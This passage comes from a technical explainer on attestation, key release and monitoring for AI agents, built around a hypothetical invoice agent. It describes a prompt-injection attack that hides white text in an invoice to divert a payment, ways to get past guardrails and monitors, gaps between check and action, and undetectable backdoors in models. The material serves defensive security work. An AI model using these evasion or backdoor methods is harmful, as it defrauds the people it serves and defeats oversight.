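5. The service verifies the document and compares the measurement with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key.
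6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key and reads the bank details.

AWS's key management service works this way with Nitro Enclaves. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes a condition that allows decryption only when the digest of the enclave's image matches the value in the policy. The company's image would have to contain the prompt, the hash of the weights, and code that checks the weights before loading them. The service refuses a request that contains no attestation document because the condition fails, as AWS explains in a similar example.

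The second encryption in step 5 stops a tampered agent from passing off a healthy machine's evidence as its own. AWS encrypts the answer with the public key in the document, so only the healthy enclave can read it.

Azure's Secure Key Release gives the protected key itself to the TEE. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* explains that the attestation conditions apply in addition to ordinary authorisation, so a matching measurement alone isn't enough to obtain the key. According to the 2024 version of this guide, a release policy could apply only to keys, not to stored passwords or certificates. A company that wanted to protect a database password this way would therefore encrypt it with a releasable key.

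The conditions in the policy determine how much the release proves. The guide's sample policy requires a machine with AMD SEV-SNP that meets Azure's standard for confidential virtual machines. Any authorised machine of that type would satisfy it, whatever agent it ran. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a stricter policy for Intel SGX that names the signer of the enclave's software. That policy would still accept any enclave from the same signer unless it also named a measurement or version. When an Azure confidential virtual machine starts, Microsoft validates its firmware measurements before releasing the keys that unlock it. This protects the disk from a machine with altered firmware, but it doesn't check the invoice agent's prompt.

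### Why key release is harder to avoid

A gateway controls access to readable data, so an attacker who gets around it can read everything. If the bank details are encrypted, an attacker with an old database password or a stolen disk gets only encrypted text and still needs the key to read it.

The company also has to look for other ways to get the key or the data. Prowler's *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, a check from a maker of cloud security tools, examines every permission to use a key intended for an enclave. If one permission lacks the attestation condition, a compromised program outside the enclave may be able to use the key without presenting any evidence. An administrator who can edit the policy can add such a permission, and a forgotten spreadsheet or an old backup may hold the bank details unencrypted. The company therefore still needs to check premise 3, but it can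 now concentrate on the key's policy and the unencrypted copies.

Releasing a data key is hard to undo because the enclave can keep it, and the service can only refuse later requests. If one key covers 2,000 suppliers, a single approval exposes all 2,000 records. With a separate key for each supplier, the agent must request a key for each new record, and the company can limit the number of requests. This makes more work for the database, which can't easily search encrypted fields, and for every other program that needs the same records.

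Encrypting records also doesn't stop an agent from taking actions. An agent that can't read a supplier's saved bank details may still be able to order a payment to an account number it found in an email. To control payments, the company should apply the same condition to the credential that authorises them. It could give the agent's enclave the signing key for payment orders only after attestation, and have the bank reject orders not signed with it. Ganesan proposes this kind of condition for agents in the cloud, with credentials that last for a single task.

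### Tokens that carry identity and evidence

A company that controls both the agent and the key service can use whatever format its cloud provider supports. If a supplier's agent asks for access, the two companies need a common format. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a standard container for claims about a device or its software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists EAT as a proposed IETF standard, RFC 9711, published in 2025, and reports that two related IETF documents on attestation results (the verifier's answers) were still drafts in May 2026.

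An EAT can describe what is running, but the gateway also has to identify the program making the request. The IETF's WIMSE group is drafting specifications for workload tokens that do this. One token ties the name of a running program to a public key. The program signs a second, short-lived token for each request to show that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the first token can't use it. A gateway could receive both tokens with an EAT and require all three to pass verification.

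### Agent Trust Infrastructure in simulation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested how much each kind of check adds. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents doing the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. Four layers of checks could block a request:

- The identity layer requires the sender to sign the request with its private key.
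- The certificate layer requires a valid certificate from an organisation that the receiver accepts.
- The attestation layer compares the agent's model, one of its tools and the hash of its system prompt with approved values.
- The policy layer applies fixed rules whenever an agent reads from or writes to a database.

A fifth layer records allowed actions in a signed log. The researchers ran 14 attacks on two of the organisations, first with no checks, then adding one layer at a time. They tested five wordings of each attack on five agent models, three times each, for up to 75 trials per case. A panel of five judge models decided whether each attack had been stopped. The table gives the percentage stopped in some of the cases.

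| Attack | No checks | Identity added | Certificates added | Attestation added | Policy rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tampered tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered system prompt | 27 | Not run | Not run | 100 | Not run |
| Forbidden write to another organisation's records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
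| Repeated transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The zeros for the replaced model are the most informative result. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, worked normally, so nothing in its behaviour stopped the attack. Valid keys and certificates didn't help either, because the substitute used the same ones. With an altered prompt, the agent's model refused only 27% of the time, so an organisation that relied on the model's refusals would have missed most of these attacks.

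The 100% figures are less surprising because the attestation layer compares the current configuration with a stored one, and no attacker in the simulation tried to falsify what it read, so a correct comparison was bound to succeed. The tool check was also fairly weak, since it identified the approved tool by its module and function name. An attacker who edited the code but kept both names would presumably have passed.

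The overall rise from 43% to 84% depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. For the altered prompt and two certificate attacks, they ran only the baseline and the layer expected to stop the attack, and inferred the remaining values. All three count as 100% contained in the final column. On the other 11 attacks, which they ran at every step, containment rose from 40% to 80%. Adding attestation accounts for about 11 points of that rise, mostly from one attack, the replaced model.

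The policy layer is directly relevant to premise 3. Its rule against writing to another organisation's records worked only if the agent called the database's write function, and its rule against repeated transactions relied on an identification number that some models left out. Both rules stopped attacks only when the agent's action took the form the rule was written for. A payment rule for the invoice agent should therefore reject any order without a valid invoice number, not only orders that repeat an earlier number.

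Legitimate work suffered little. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without the checks and 92% with them, over 90 trials in each condition.

Several weaknesses make the smaller differences hard to interpret. The agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, and newer ones might refuse more or fewer attacks unaided. Four of the five judges were also models under test, so some graded their own transcripts, although the judges agreed on 96% of votes. Some runs also contained empty replies, which the judges may have scored as real answers. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points in untargeted attacks as noise.

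The checks for one request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. Verifying identities and certificates took 151 microseconds, and the attestation comparison took 0.2, excluding the time to hash the prompt. Signatures and comparisons are therefore fast, but these figures don't include sending evidence over a network or collecting it from trusted hardware, which can take seconds, as it did with Omega.

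### The released software

All eight simulated organisations ran in one process on one computer. The attestation layer checked the first agent that a request reached, not the agent that sent it, so the experiment mainly tested whether an organisation could detect changes to its own agents. The accounts department instead needs to check an agent that asks for its data.

Nguyen and Husain released a separate software package to address this problem, with a library, a command-line tool and a proxy that an organisation places in front of its agents. An agent's home organisation issues it a WIMSE identity token, which can record the approved model, tools and prompt hash. If the token contains this record, each request must also include an EAT, a signed report of what the agent is running now. The receiving organisation's proxy compares the report with the record. None of the containment figures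 come from this package.

The package has no hardware root of trust. The computer that hosts the calling agent produces the report, so an attacker who controls that computer can report the approved prompt while running a different one. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and suggest using TPMs or TEEs to fix it, but they haven't implemented either.

Even with hardware attestation, the caller's organisation would still choose the reference values. If a supplier's agent asked a company for payment records, the company could learn only that the agent matched the configuration the supplier had approved. A dishonest supplier could approve a prompt that told the agent to copy every record it saw, and the report would still match. Before granting access, the company should therefore ask for the full prompt and tool definitions, have its own reviewers examine them, and accept only the hashes they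 approve.

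## What changes between the check and the action

Suppose the invoice agent passes every check at nine o'clock, and the gateway gives it access to the suppliers' bank details. The agent sends its next payment at half past nine. Premise 4, that nothing relevant changes between the check and the action, has to hold for those thirty minutes, but evidence collected at nine can't show that it does.

A system can change after it is checked and before it acts, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, point out that attestation gives no information about the time between two measurements. Malware can install itself after one check, run, and delete itself before the next, and both checks will pass.

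An agent can change in more ways than most software. Someone may alter a component that the company measures, such as a tool. The agent's stored state, meaning its memory and the documents it retrieves, changes as it works. Or only the input may change, such as when a new invoice arrives. Checking more often helps a great deal with altered components, sometimes helps with stored state, and does not help with input.

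### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the company attests the agent once an hour and an attacker replaces its prompt at a random moment. The next check is 30 minutes away on average, so an agent that makes one tool call every two seconds will make about 900 calls before the check can detect the change. With time T between checks and time g between calls, the average is T/(2g) calls. Checking every five minutes reduces it to 75, and checking every minute reduces it to 15.

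Two seconds between tool calls is realistic. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.7 seconds for an agent running on GPT-4o.

An attacker who knows the timetable can change the prompt just after an hourly check, which gives them the full hour, or 1,800 calls, before the next one. They can also restore the original prompt before that check. A change that lasts ten seconds allows five tool calls, one of which could be a payment. If it starts at a random moment, it has a 0.3% chance of overlapping with an hourly check and a 17% chance of overlapping with a check that runs every minute.

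De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's RATA detects changes that somebody has already undone. *CASU* (2022) explains that RATA adds a small hardware component that logs when the program memory last changed, in a place no software can modify. The device then includes that time in its evidence.

RATA is for small embedded devices, but the extendable registers in a TPM or a TDX machine could serve a similar purpose for the invoice agent. If the loader extends a register every time it loads a prompt, restoring the old prompt can't remove the entry for the altered one. However, editing the prompt directly in memory would leave no entry.

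### Shortening the gap

Short-lived tokens limit how long an agent can use an old result if each new token requires a new measurement. If tokens last five minutes but the company measures the machine hourly, an altered agent can keep renewing its token until the next hourly check. If every token request triggers a measurement, the altered agent loses access after an average of two and a half minutes, or 75 calls. Entra re-evaluates its policies at each token request, but it has no condition for the prompt, so it would approve the altered agent again.

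The company could go further and attest the agent at every request for data. This is practical for the prompt, settings and tool definitions, which take almost no time to hash. Weights can exceed 100 GB, and reading 100 GB at 5 GB per second takes 20 seconds. It makes more sense to measure the small components each time and keep the weights on a disk whose contents the machine checks as it reads them.

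Even then, a gap remains between check and action within the agent's own task. The invoice agent might match an invoice to a purchase order, then pay it after somebody has cancelled the order. Lilienthal and Hong examined 66 realistic tasks in banking, travel and office work and judged that 56 could contain such a gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

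Lilienthal and Hong's most effective remedy was to fuse the two tool calls into one operation, which cut the gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. However, their automatic detector for finding calls to fuse, which relied on tool descriptions, found at most 25% of the vulnerable sequences. With all their defences active, the share of the agent's runs that contained a vulnerability fell only from 12% to 8%. For the invoice agent, the company can identify the important sequence by hand and have the payment tool recheck the purchase order and the supplier's account number in the same database transaction that issues the payment.

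### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

A machine can also keep measuring itself while the agent works. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has drafted a framework for this with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) sets out three layers of evidence for software running in a TEE.

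| Layer | What it measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE's hardware report, firmware versions, start-up chain and debugging status | Mainly at start-up |
| Image | Software images, model files, approved data sources, system prompts and filter rules | At start-up and when software containers start or change |
| Runtime | The kernel's tables and modules, newly loaded programs, new processes and outgoing network connections | Every 60 seconds by default |

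The 60-second default applies to the runtime layer. The framework measures the system prompt when the software loads it, so the routine checks mostly look for tampering with the system around the agent. The framework also verifies the weights at loading, using authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file. This avoids a separate pass over a very large file.

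A component inside or next to the TEE compares the evidence with the approved values and publishes a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail. While operators are still learning what is normal, an alert lets them record unusual behaviour without cutting off access. If the verdict is fail, the key service withholds the agent's keys. A machine that sends no evidence for two intervals also counts as failed, so an attacker cannot avoid a bad verdict by blocking the reports.

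Spina and colleagues recommend that a workload's identity credentials last no longer than two to three check intervals. At the default setting, a change made just after a check could go unnoticed for one minute, and a credential issued just before the next check could last another three minutes. The altered agent could then make about 120 calls in those four minutes unless the company revoked the credential sooner. The framework also supports checks on demand, so the company could request one before each large payment.

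The draft leaves two problems for future work, which are how agents in separate TEEs should attest to each other and how to repeat attestation in the middle of a session. It has a place for reports that a model's outputs have drifted, but no format for them yet. The runtime layer also does not cover attacks that change data without changing how the program runs. For example, if the payment tool keeps its €10,000 limit as a number in memory, an attacker who changes that number may not trigger any signal.

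The framework was still open for public review in September 2026, according to *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* (Rogers, 2026). Rogers is the chief executive of Invary, which sells runtime checks of this kind.

### When a tool changes

Suppose the invoice agent downloads a tool's definition from an outside MCP server each morning. One day the definition includes a new instruction to skip the purchase-order check for urgent invoices. Planting instructions in a tool's definition is a form of tool poisoning, which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. The new definition has a different hash, so the next attestation check will fail. More frequent checks will catch the change sooner.

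The company can use a better check than a timer here, because it knows when the change can happen. The agent's software can hash each definition as it arrives and reject an unapproved one before the model reads it. The same applies to tools that the agent acquires while running, such as a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Zhou's proposed certificate check would block the agent at its next access request, and the fixed set of tools that Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest would keep it from acquiring the browser.

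More frequent checks don't help if the server's operator rewrites the tool's code but keeps its definition, because the company can hash only the definition.

### When memory changes

The invoice agent might keep notes on its suppliers and, after reading an email, record that one of them has moved to a new bank account. If the email was fraudulent, the note could misdirect payments for months after the email has left the agent's context.

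Zhou's certificates leave memory out of the certified hash so that an agent doesn't lose access every time it stores something. The company would therefore never detect the false note through this hash, however often it checked. Adding the notes to the measurement wouldn't be enough, because every legitimate note also changes their hash, and nobody can supply a reference value for contents that nobody has reviewed.

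The company has to organise the memory so that there is an approved value to check it against. It could restore an approved copy of the notes at the start of each session, which would limit a false note to one session. It could also keep account numbers in a separate file that the agent can read but not edit. A member of staff would approve each change and send the new hash to the verifier, and frequent checks would then protect the file as effectively as they protect the prompt. A signed log of who wrote each note would be weaker protection, because it would correctly record the genuine agent as the author of the false note.

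Retrieved documents raise the same problem. In MITRE's framework, the list of approved data sources can include hashes of document collections. This would work for a price list that changes once a month, but a mailbox changes all day, so the list of approved sources can only identify the mailbox itself. The runtime checks can then confirm that the agent connects to the approved mailbox, but this would not catch the fraudulent email, which arrived in that mailbox.

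### When only the input changes

Prompt injection can redirect the invoice agent without changing anything that the company measures:

1. At 9:00 the agent passes attestation, and the gateway gives it a token.
2. At 9:01 it opens an invoice containing small white text that human readers are unlikely to notice. The text tells the agent that the supplier has a new bank account and that the purchase order has already been checked.
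3. The model follows these instructions and orders a payment of €9,000 to the attacker's account. The amount is below the €10,000 limit, so the agent doesn't ask a person.
4. At 9:02 the machine measures everything again. The weights, prompt, tools and code all match their reference values.

The second check is correct because the approved configuration is still running. The probability of an action a, p(a | c, x), depends on both the configuration c and the input x. Attestation establishes c, but whoever writes the invoice chooses x. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, and Zhou notes that nothing in that sequence reliably separates the tool definitions from the rest of the text.

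The company could hash each invoice, but it would have no reference value to compare a new invoice's hash with. Requiring suppliers to sign their invoices would reduce the number of people who could plant instructions. It wouldn't stop a dishonest supplier or an attacker who had taken over an honest supplier's invoicing system.

Nguyen and Husain's simulation is consistent with this. With attestation on, 52% of prompt injections failed, almost the same share as with no checks. Their attestation ran only once per request, but repeating it would have rechecked the same unchanged model, tool and prompt.

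Monitoring what the agent does can catch some of these attacks. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system for monitoring agents on shared supercomputers. An agent there may have valid credentials but read instructions that another user has planted. AEGIS records the agent's file accesses, network connections and program launches. Once a second, it compares them with a profile of what the task allows, and can suspend or end the job after a violation.

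AEGIS detected all four types of attack in every trial, with a median delay of half a second. When the researchers lengthened the interval between checks to ten seconds, the delay rose to five seconds. They launched each attack halfway between checks, so the test design determined these delays, but the results show that the comparison itself takes almost no time. Before detection, the agents sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so even the smallest leak could have contained one.

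Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can't flag an action that its profile permits. The invoice agent's fraudulent payment uses the approved tool, connects to the approved bank and sends a normal amount of data. AEGIS would not stop it unless the profile also listed the accounts the agent may pay and the monitor could read the account number in each order.

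## Attesting guardrails and test results

Premise 5, that the approved configuration is safe, needs more evidence than a matching measurement, and property attestation is an attempt to supply some. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier checks for a specific configuration in ordinary remote attestation, but for a property in property attestation, where a trusted authority supplies the measurements of the configurations that have that property.

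A developer can use property attestation to prove that a stated safeguard ran before an agent gave a response, or that a particular model got a particular test result. The company can test its own invoice agent, so proofs about that agent mainly protect against mistakes, such as releasing an untested version. They matter more when the agent belongs to someone else. Suppose a supplier's agent asks for the company's payment records so it can chase late payments. The company's reviewers want to read the agent's system prompt, but the supplier refuses because the prompt is a trade secret.

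### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or responses and blocks those that break its rules. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system to catch developers who advertise a guardrail but skip it or weaken it. The agent itself stays private:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside an open-source program, the wrapper, and starts the wrapper in a TEE, which measures it.
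2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the TEE does not measure.
3. The wrapper passes the user's input x to the agent, applies the guardrail and obtains a response r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the TEE signs d together with the wrapper's measurement.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, and recomputes d from the input and response.

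The supplier could use this to show that a guardrail had checked each of its agent's messages, without revealing the prompt.

The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 in an AWS Nitro Enclave. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. To simulate tampering, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. All these attacks altered something covered by a hash or signature, so the results show that the software works as designed, but not how it performs against a developer who leaves those parts unchanged.

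Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. In the Llama Guard test, the average response took 2.83 seconds to generate instead of 2.05. Producing each attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave also needed a larger rented computer at 18.5 times the price, $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. A month of continuous use would cost about $140 instead of $8, which is a small sum for an agent that handles payments.

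### Unsafe responses with valid proofs

Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in the researchers' test, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56. At that rate, 46 of every 100 unsafe responses from an agent would get through, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

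Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until a harmful response passes, instead of relying on chance errors. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs.

The private agent can also be a threat to the wrapper. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, for instance by getting the enclave's attestation service to sign a response that the guardrail never checked. The wrapper's measurement would still match, because the TEE took it before the agent loaded. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts and other text that the enclave can't execute. That would suit a supplier who wants to hide a prompt, but it would rule out private tools.

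Two details of the prototype weaken its proofs further. It called Llama Guard 3 through an outside service, so the measured code shows where the wrapper sent the text but not which model classified it. In the version for chat platforms, the signature covers the response but not the input. If an agent signed the answer "approved" for one invoice, its developer could present the same proof with a different invoice.

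Even a signature over both doesn't prevent a developer from repeating a request until the agent gives the desired answer, then showing only that one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* points out that such a binding ties an outcome to an attested state without showing that the model would have produced no other. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers issue nonces that soon expire, which limits the time for retries, or ask for proof of a whole session so that earlier answers are visible.

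Better guardrails would reduce the errors, but only up to a theoretical limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every program in a dangerous set, and complete if it blocks only those programs. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program belongs to a non-trivial set of this kind, so no algorithmic guardrail can be both sound and complete for such a set.

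This result poses only a limited problem for the invoice agent. A guardrail can still stop every harmful program if it is allowed to block some harmless ones too. A payment order is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. Ordinary code can check without error whether the amount is below €10,000 and the account number is on an approved list, although neither check shows that the company owes the money.

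### Proving that a monitor checked each action

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends the idea from responses to actions. The system is for regulators who want to observe an agent before it goes on the market. For each user request, KNOX writes a manifest of the tool calls it expects, the system calls it permits, the regulations that apply and the conditions for stopping. A monitor inside a TEE checks every action against the manifest before the agent carries it out, and blocks any that don't match. KNOX also records each action and verdict in a signed history that several regulators can check independently. The paper reports that attestation added less than 1% to the running time on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100.

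A history of this kind would show which tools the supplier's agent had called with the company's payment records. Its value depends on what the manifest permits. If the manifest allows the agent to email the records to a third party, the history would show no violation when the agent did so. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with regulations, so a signed "allowed" for compliance may accurately record a wrong judgement.

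### Binding a score to a model

Developers usually publish test results in a model card, a short document that describes a model's training, intended uses and performance. Readers have to take the developer's word for the figures. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, showed how to replace that trust with a signature from a TEE. The enclave loads the model M and the test dataset D, runs the test, and signs

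Sign(h(M), h(D), accuracy)

where h is a hash function. Anyone who has the two hashes can then confirm which model and dataset produced the accuracy. The same method works for fairness and robustness scores, and for a record that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

These attestations can be chained. One shows that the model with hash h(M) scored 86%, and another shows that a model with the same hash produced a given answer. Together they show that the answer came from a model that scored 86%.

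Laminator was an early step, tested on small classifiers. Two later systems apply the approach to language models.

| | Laminator | Attestable Audits | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel SGX | AWS Nitro Enclaves | Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 |
| Models tested | Six classifiers with up to 14.7 million parameters | Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini |
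| What the signature binds to the score | Hashes of the model and test dataset | Hashes of the model, test code and test dataset | Hashes of the model, tokenizer and test dataset, plus the GPU's evidence |
| Cost of attesting a test | At most 0.35% more time | About twice the price of a CPU test without an enclave | 0.1% to 11% of the total time |

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. The auditor sends encrypted test questions to an enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the signed result in a public log. When the model later goes into service, another enclave runs it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signature that links the model, the prompt, the response and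 the score.

The prototype ran on CPUs and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. The researchers put its cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio matches their CPU run without an enclave. At their prices, the enclave costs $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. They expect that an enclave with a suitable GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

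Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to test a quantised copy of the model. The copy scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, while the full-precision model scored 58.9% on a GPU with a different context size. The protocol includes a signed record that the copy came from the original, and they suggest that a developer could audit the copy and deploy the original. The gap in scores is a reason not to accept the copy's audit in place of an audit of the original.

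PAL\*M removes much of the cost by including the GPU in the protected environment. It also deals with test datasets too large for the enclave's memory. If the enclave hashed such a dataset once and then read questions from an ordinary disk, the host could swap a question in between. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record dᵢ with its position i as it reads it, and multiplies the results together modulo a large prime:

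h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

The product is the same whatever order the software reads the records in, so random sampling causes no false alarms. Skipping a hard question or replacing it with an easy one changes the product. This protection took 8% to 11% of the MMLU test's total time, compared with 1% to 2.5% when the dataset fitted in memory.

Proofs for single answers add much more overhead. With Llama-3.1-8B, the time for one answer rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the machine hashed the whole model. For a session of 50 prompts, it rose only from 227 to 256 seconds because the machine hashed the model just once. An agent that processes a day's invoices in one session could spread the hashing time across them in the same way.

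### What an attested score is worth

An attested score is only as informative as the test. Laminator notes that attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that it was correct. A signed MMLU score proves that a model answered questions on 57 subjects, which reveals little about whether it would pay a forged invoice. Even a relevant test covers only some of the cases the agent will meet. If the invoice agent handles 500 test invoices without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate on similar invoices is below 0.6%. At 1,000 invoices a day, that still allows an average of up to six errors a day. The bound also may not hold for an attacker's invoices, which need not resemble the ones in the test.

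A true score can also mislead because of how the developer obtained it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a laboratory that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best scorer. Suppose 27 variants each have a 90% chance of handling any one of 200 test invoices correctly. If their errors are independent, the best scorer will get about 94% on average, and attestation would confirm that score even though the variant is no better than the rest. Scores can also mislead when test questions leak into training data. The paper cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

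Attestation still removes two simpler ways to cheat. A developer can't report 95% when the model scored 80%, because the signature covers the real score. Nor can the developer test a careful model and then deploy a cheaper one, provided the access check compares the deployed model's hash with the one in the result. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about one attested configuration doesn't carry over to a changed one. Schnabl and colleagues add that the same check catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results. Instead of having to take the developer's claim on trust, the company can look at the test and ignore the score if the questions aren't relevant.

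Trask and colleagues used an enclave with an H100 GPU to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on private safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. They believe it was the first such test to protect both a frontier developer's weights and another organisation's private benchmark. Each side checked the enclave's attestation evidence before sending anything. Either side could also hide parts of its code, as long as those parts called only approved functions that can't send data out.

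The researchers argue that a cloud provider and a hardware maker would have to collude to break this secrecy, but the TEE.fail attack shows that physical access to the machines can be enough. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so a more suspicious evaluator could ask for a data centre run by someone else.

### A rule for the invoice agent

The three schemes for test results have no separate entry for an agent's system prompt or tools. Their signatures bind a score to a model, and the same model could pass the company's test with one prompt and fail it with another. PAL\*M lets developers add scripts that measure new properties, so the company could write a script that runs the whole agent on test invoices and hashes the model, prompt, tool definitions and settings along with the score. The accounts department could then require the following.

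1. Before the agent can read supplier records, its current measurements must match a configuration named in an attested test result.
2. The result must come from the accounts department's own test code and invoices. These should include forged invoices and hidden instructions, and the department should keep them from the team that builds the agent.
3. The department sets the pass mark in advance and issues one nonce for each permitted attempt, so that the team can't run 27 versions and submit the best.
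4. Before the bank accepts a payment order, the order must carry a signed statement from the payment check. The statement must cover the invoice, the amount, the account number and a fresh nonce.

Requirement 4 should use fixed rules in measured code, because a classifier would add little if it were as inaccurate as Llama Guard 3 was on unsafe content. The statement would then prove that the code compared this order with the €10,000 limit and the list of approved accounts. This is stronger evidence here than a test score, because it concerns the payment about to be made.

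The rule can also resolve the dispute with the supplier. The supplier can load its secret prompt into an enclave, and the company can load its secret test cases. The company receives a score and a hash of the configuration, and gives access only to an agent with that hash. Because the company never reads the prompt, it learns only how the agent behaved on the cases it included. A prompt that told the agent to copy the records only after a certain date could pass every test. The company should still limit the agent to that supplier's own records and block every outgoing address except the one the agent needs.

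## Why a verified model can still behave unexpectedly

A reviewer who could read a supplier's secret prompt would notice an instruction to copy records after a certain date. Training could give a model the same behavior without any written instruction. The company might have the model's whole file, check its hash, and still approve an agent that starts copying records next January. Premise 5, that the approved configuration is safe, therefore depends on how much anyone can learn about a model from its weights and from tests.

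### What the weights reveal

With the weights, the company can run the model on any invoice and record every intermediate number, but it can't work out from the file how the model will respond to every invoice that might arrive. In the payment tool's code, a reviewer can find the line that compares the amount with €10,000 and follow what happens on either side of it. The model has no such line. Whatever it learned about payment limits is spread across many weights that also affect other behavior, and no general method turns those weights back into rules. The company can't test every input either, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500, or 10^2,500, possible texts of 500 tokens.

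A calculation can be hard to predict even when it is short and public. Anyone can read and run the code of SHA-256, but nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. Suppose a model hashed each invoice's reference number and approved the payment whenever the hash matched a value stored in its weights. An auditor who understood every weight would find the stored value but still not know which reference number triggers the payment.

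### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents mathematical proofs based on this kind of asymmetry. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers a model that does well on the bank's test data, then sells applicants a way to always get their loans approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request.

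The honest training algorithm, Train, produces a classifier h that gives each input x one of two answers, +1 or −1. The attacker replaces it with an algorithm that produces a different classifier, h̃, and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test D can tell the two classifiers apart, meaning that the difference

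|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]|

is too small to be of any use. The strength of this guarantee depends on what D may examine. Under black-box undetectability, D can only send inputs to the classifier and look at the answers. Under white-box undetectability, D also receives the complete description of the classifier, including every weight.

The black-box result holds for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), which digital signatures also require. The attacker adds a signature check alongside the original classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check determines the output; otherwise, the original classifier does. Nobody without the private key can find any input on which the original and modified classifiers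 differ.

In an invoice, the message could be the supplier's name and the amount, and the signature could be in a long reference number. The model would respond normally to every test invoice the company's reviewers made up. Reading the weights helps here, because the researchers didn't try to hide the signature check from someone who has them. An auditor who found the check couldn't trigger it, but could reject the model. But the check can be only four layers deep, so it wouldn't make a large network any deeper.

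For the white-box result, the researchers had to work with a much narrower class of models. A random Fourier feature network has a single hidden layer and answers with the sign of a weighted sum:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

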